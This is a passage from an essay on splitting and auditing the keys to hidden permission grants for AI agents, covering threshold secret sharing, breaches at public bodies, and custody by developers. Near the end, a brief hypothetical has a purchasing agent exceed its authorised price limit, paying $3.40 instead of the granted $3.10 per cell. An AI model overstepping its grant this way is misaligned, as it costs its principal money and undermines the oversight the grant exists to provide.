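Splitting the key removes the dependence on a single custodian. Suppose the key to a grant is the number 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The issuer picks two random numbers, here 5 and 3, and computes 42 + 5x + 3x² for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each holder receives one of the results, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. The first three can recover the key as 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42, and any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders can't, because many formulas of this kind fit their two results, each with a different key. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two results reveal nothing about the key.

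If each holder has an independent 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker gets at least three pieces is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single holder. The same sum shows how often lawful access fails. If each holder has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, at least three are missing about 0.9 percent of the time, while a single holder would be missing 10 percent of the time. Requiring all five pieces would reduce the attacker's chance to about one in 3.2 million, but lawful access would then fail 41 percent of the time.

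Real holders are unlikely to be independent. They would probably all run the same key-splitting software, and several might use the same cloud provider. If a shared flaw has a 1 percent chance of exposing all five at once, the attacker's chance rises to about 1.1 percent, roughly nine times the original figure. A government shutdown could make several public bodies unavailable on the same day. Holders in one country also answer to the same legislature, which could order them all to cooperate. Choosing holders with different suppliers, and perhaps in different countries, would help but would also slow lawful access.

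### The case against built-in access

Security experts have argued about schemes like these since the 1990s, when the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government master key. The government abandoned the idea, but by 2015 the FBI's director and Britain's prime minister were again asking for access to encrypted messages. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) replied by examining what it calls exceptional access, which lets authorities read data in a way that wasn't part of the original transaction.

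One of their main objections is that access built for the authorities becomes a target, since whoever steals the keys can read whatever the authorities can. In one of their examples, unknown intruders used a wiretapping feature built into a Vodafone Greece phone switch for lawful surveillance. They listened to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005.

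Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders. Abelson and colleagues argue that this would be impractical for police, who want access quickly.

Access is also hard to confine to one jurisdiction, which the paper suggests may be the greatest obstacle. If Britain can demand a key, China can too. In the paper's example, a British developer might have to give Chinese police access to a messaging app with users in China. It is hard to think of a key holder that both governments would accept. Grants can cross borders too. A German manufacturer's agent might order battery cells from a Korean supplier through an American gateway, and authorities in all three countries could claim a right to read the grant.

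### Three breaches at public bodies

A good deal of recent evidence supports the objection that built-in access becomes a target. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, and much of its confidential information about them passes through email. On 11 February 2025 it learned of unusual activity between an administrative account and staff mailboxes, and disabled the account the next day. In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported no sign of an effect on the financial sector. By 8 April the OCC (2025) had found that the intruder's access included "highly sensitive information relating to the financial condition" of banks.

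These official statements don't include the number of emails. In a letter to the Treasury secretary, SIFMA (2025) and three other trade groups cite Bloomberg's figure of about 148,000 emails, with access going back to roughly May 2023.

The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives that it had reset all the credentials in its Microsoft systems and increased its oversight of the contractors who manage its email. It also ordered outside reviews of the two systems banks use to send it files. JPMorgan Chase and BNY Mellon temporarily stopped sharing information with it electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). In 2026 the agency began to align its own security controls with the programme it uses to examine banks, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

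Attackers also targeted the federal courts' electronic filing system, which stores sealed records alongside public ones. On 7 August 2025 the judiciary acknowledged "escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature" in U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025), but did not say how many documents or courts were affected. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025), the hackers went after sealed documents in espionage and other sensitive cases, using weaknesses similar to those in an attack five years earlier. Counting institutions can be misleading, since dozens of separate courts depended on the same filing system.

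Some courts responded by returning to paper. On 24 July, Southern Florida ordered lawyers to file sealed criminal documents as hard copies (Bloomberg Government, *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases*, 2025). In September the courts' administrative office introduced a national rule, giving courts less than 24 hours' notice (Karth, *Implementation of the Sealed Document Security (SDS) Program*, 2025). Lawyers can still file sealed documents electronically, but nobody can view them through the filing system. A party entitled to read one has to ask the clerk for a paper copy (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, *Sealed and Restricted Document Access*, 2025). The judiciary also now plans to replace the whole system two to three years earlier than scheduled and has chosen six courts to test the first parts (U.S. Courts, *Judges Outline Accelerated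 Modernization of Case Management System*, 2026).

In 2016, hackers looking for information they could trade on broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings. They exploited a flaw in the part of the system that companies use for test filings, which sometimes contained unpublished results. Traders then bought and sold shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October that year and made at least $4.1 million, according to the charges described in CyberScoop's *Two Ukrainians charged with hacking into SEC’s EDGAR database*. The SEC (2019) brought its case against nine defendants on 15 January 2019.

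Clayton (2019) recalls in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* that he learned of the intrusion only in August 2017, while he was the SEC's chairman. He disclosed it on 20 September, and another commissioner said that day that he too had only recently heard about it (ThinkAdvisor, 2017). The SEC had patched the flaw soon after finding it. Clayton later authorised the agency to hire more staff and outside help immediately, according to Mondaq, a legal news site, and the agency spent the following months reviewing and upgrading its systems.

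Abelson and colleagues also list large thefts from private firms, including one of personal data on 80 million people from the health insurer Anthem, so the cases above don't show that public bodies are worse custodians than companies. The EDGAR thieves profited because they read the results before publication, and a stolen price ceiling is likewise most useful while the agent is still bargaining. A company could therefore limit the damage from a theft by publishing a commitment when it issues a grant but depositing the text only after the grant expires. Anyone could still detect a changed text, although the regulator would have to chase companies that never deposited one. The delay wouldn't protect a diagnosis or a client's name, which stay sensitive long after the grant expires.

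### A grant isn't a private conversation

Abelson and colleagues wrote about messages and phones. Several of their objections are weaker when applied to a company's permission grant, because it is a business record.

Modern messaging apps use a new key for each exchange and delete it right after, so someone who breaks in later can't read old messages. Exceptional access would undo that protection. But a company needs to keep its grants anyway, to settle disputes and satisfy auditors, so adding a custodian removes much less protection. The paper acknowledges that many corporations already keep spare keys to their employees' devices, but warns that extending this practice to the whole world would be hard.

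Speed also matters less, because an auditor or a court usually reads a grant weeks or months after the event. That leaves time to fetch keys from offline storage and get three holders to agree. A runtime monitor can't wait that long, but it can use a yes-or-no answer about the grant instead of the text. Hasbini raises a harder case. An EU rule gives a bank four hours to report a major incident, and he thinks this may require a key on the regulator's side. He leaves open how that key would be recovered. The regulator may not need one, since the bank has to write the report and can open its own grants.

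The paper also warns that someone with the key to an encrypted message can often forge messages as well as read them. The issuer can avoid this problem by signing the grant with a separate key that the custodian never receives.

Calling the grant a business record doesn't make a store of keys or grants less attractive to thieves, and it doesn't settle which country may demand its text. A company can choose custodians in its home country and make foreign authorities apply through them, but a foreign state can still pressure the company's subsidiary there.

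The distinction also fails for many individuals. A patient who lets an agent move her dialysis appointments hasn't created a business record in the ordinary sense, and her instructions may be part of a long private conversation with the agent. Her grant should be protected more like a message. No regulator should routinely receive a copy, and anyone who wants to open it should first need a judge's approval.

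For company grants, the most defensible arrangement is probably for the issuer to keep the text, with an encrypted backup under a split key. Investigators would use the backup if the issuer had failed or refused to cooperate, or if asking it would alert a suspect. The financial trade groups want something close to the first part of this arrangement, in which banks could keep sensitive data on their own systems and examiners would read it on site or on the bank's computers, with limits on copying. A breach at a regulator would then expose less. But the groups also want banks to be able to redact details such as vendors' names, and an examiner who can't see the name of a data broker may miss the most important part of the grant.

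### Recording every opening

Anyone who can open hidden grants also needs watching, because an official might look up a former spouse's purchases or sell a company's price limits. With a split key, an opening could work like this:

1. The investigator writes a request that identifies the grant, the legal power and the reason for reading it. A senior official or a judge approves the request.
2. The investigator posts a commitment to the request in a transparency log. The log shows that somebody opened a grant, but not whose grant it was or why.
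3. Each holder reads the request, compares it with the commitment in the log, and only then contributes its piece of the key.
4. After a fixed period, as under American wiretap law, the holders notify the principal, unless a judge extends the delay to protect an investigation.

An official trying to avoid the log would have to persuade three holders to break the rules. The other arrangements give weaker protection. An auditor with its own key can decrypt a copy on its own computer without anyone else knowing. A regulator with readable copies can record each opening, but it runs the logging system itself. A tamper-resistant chip could hold the auditor's key and use it only when given proof of a log entry, but everyone would then have to trust the chip's maker.

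A log is also of little use if nobody reads it. After the 2025 breach, the OCC searched email logs going back to 2022. These covered the period when the intruder was reading its mail, but the warning came from Microsoft. An outside body should compare the openings in the log with approved requests and ask about any opening without an approved request.

A principal who is told that a grant has been opened can challenge a bad reason for opening it. Notice also matters after a theft. American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred, while federal agencies only have to notify affected firms as quickly as practicable. SIFMA and the other trade groups propose that agencies be required to notify firms within 72 hours.

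Penalties need to exist before anyone breaks the rules. The trade groups cite a 2025 inspector general's report that found the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had no guidance on consequences for employees responsible for breaches of confidential supervisory information. A law could make it an offence to open a grant without an approved reason or to fail to log an opening. It should also penalise holders that refuse valid requests, because otherwise every holder would be safer keeping grants secret.

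None of this controls what an official does with a text after reading it. The custodian can make copying harder by showing the text on its own screen and blocking downloads and printing, but the official can still photograph the screen.

### The developer as custodian

If the company that develops an agent held its customers' hidden grants, a breach there could expose thousands of them at once. The developer may also be the party under investigation. The arrangement may still look convenient, because the developer often runs the agent and stores its instructions, and it could keep all the grants in one format.

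Suppose the battery manufacturer's agent may pay up to $3.10 a cell but buys 40,000 cells at $3.40, which costs the manufacturer an extra $12,000. If the manufacturer has the grant, it can show that the agent exceeded its authority and blame the developer. If the grant disappears, the developer can suggest that the manufacturer had set a higher limit. A commitment prevents the developer from substituting a grant with a $3.50 limit, but the developer could still lose the real one or take a year to find it.

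The developer also has a reason to delay when its customer is the suspect. A developer that quickly hands over a customer's price-fixing grant may lose that customer and worry others. If the same fault has affected many customers, the developer would decide how many of their grants an investigator sees.

The simplest precaution is for every principal to keep its own signed copy of each grant, along with the salt. The developer could also hold one of five key pieces and step aside whenever an investigation concerns its agent. Three of the other four holders would then have to act. If each still has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, lawful access would fail 5.2 percent of the time instead of 0.9 percent. If the issuer held another piece and was also a suspect, all three remaining holders would have to be available, and access would fail 27 percent of the time. Giving all five pieces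 to bodies that neither built the agent nor issued the grant would be safer.
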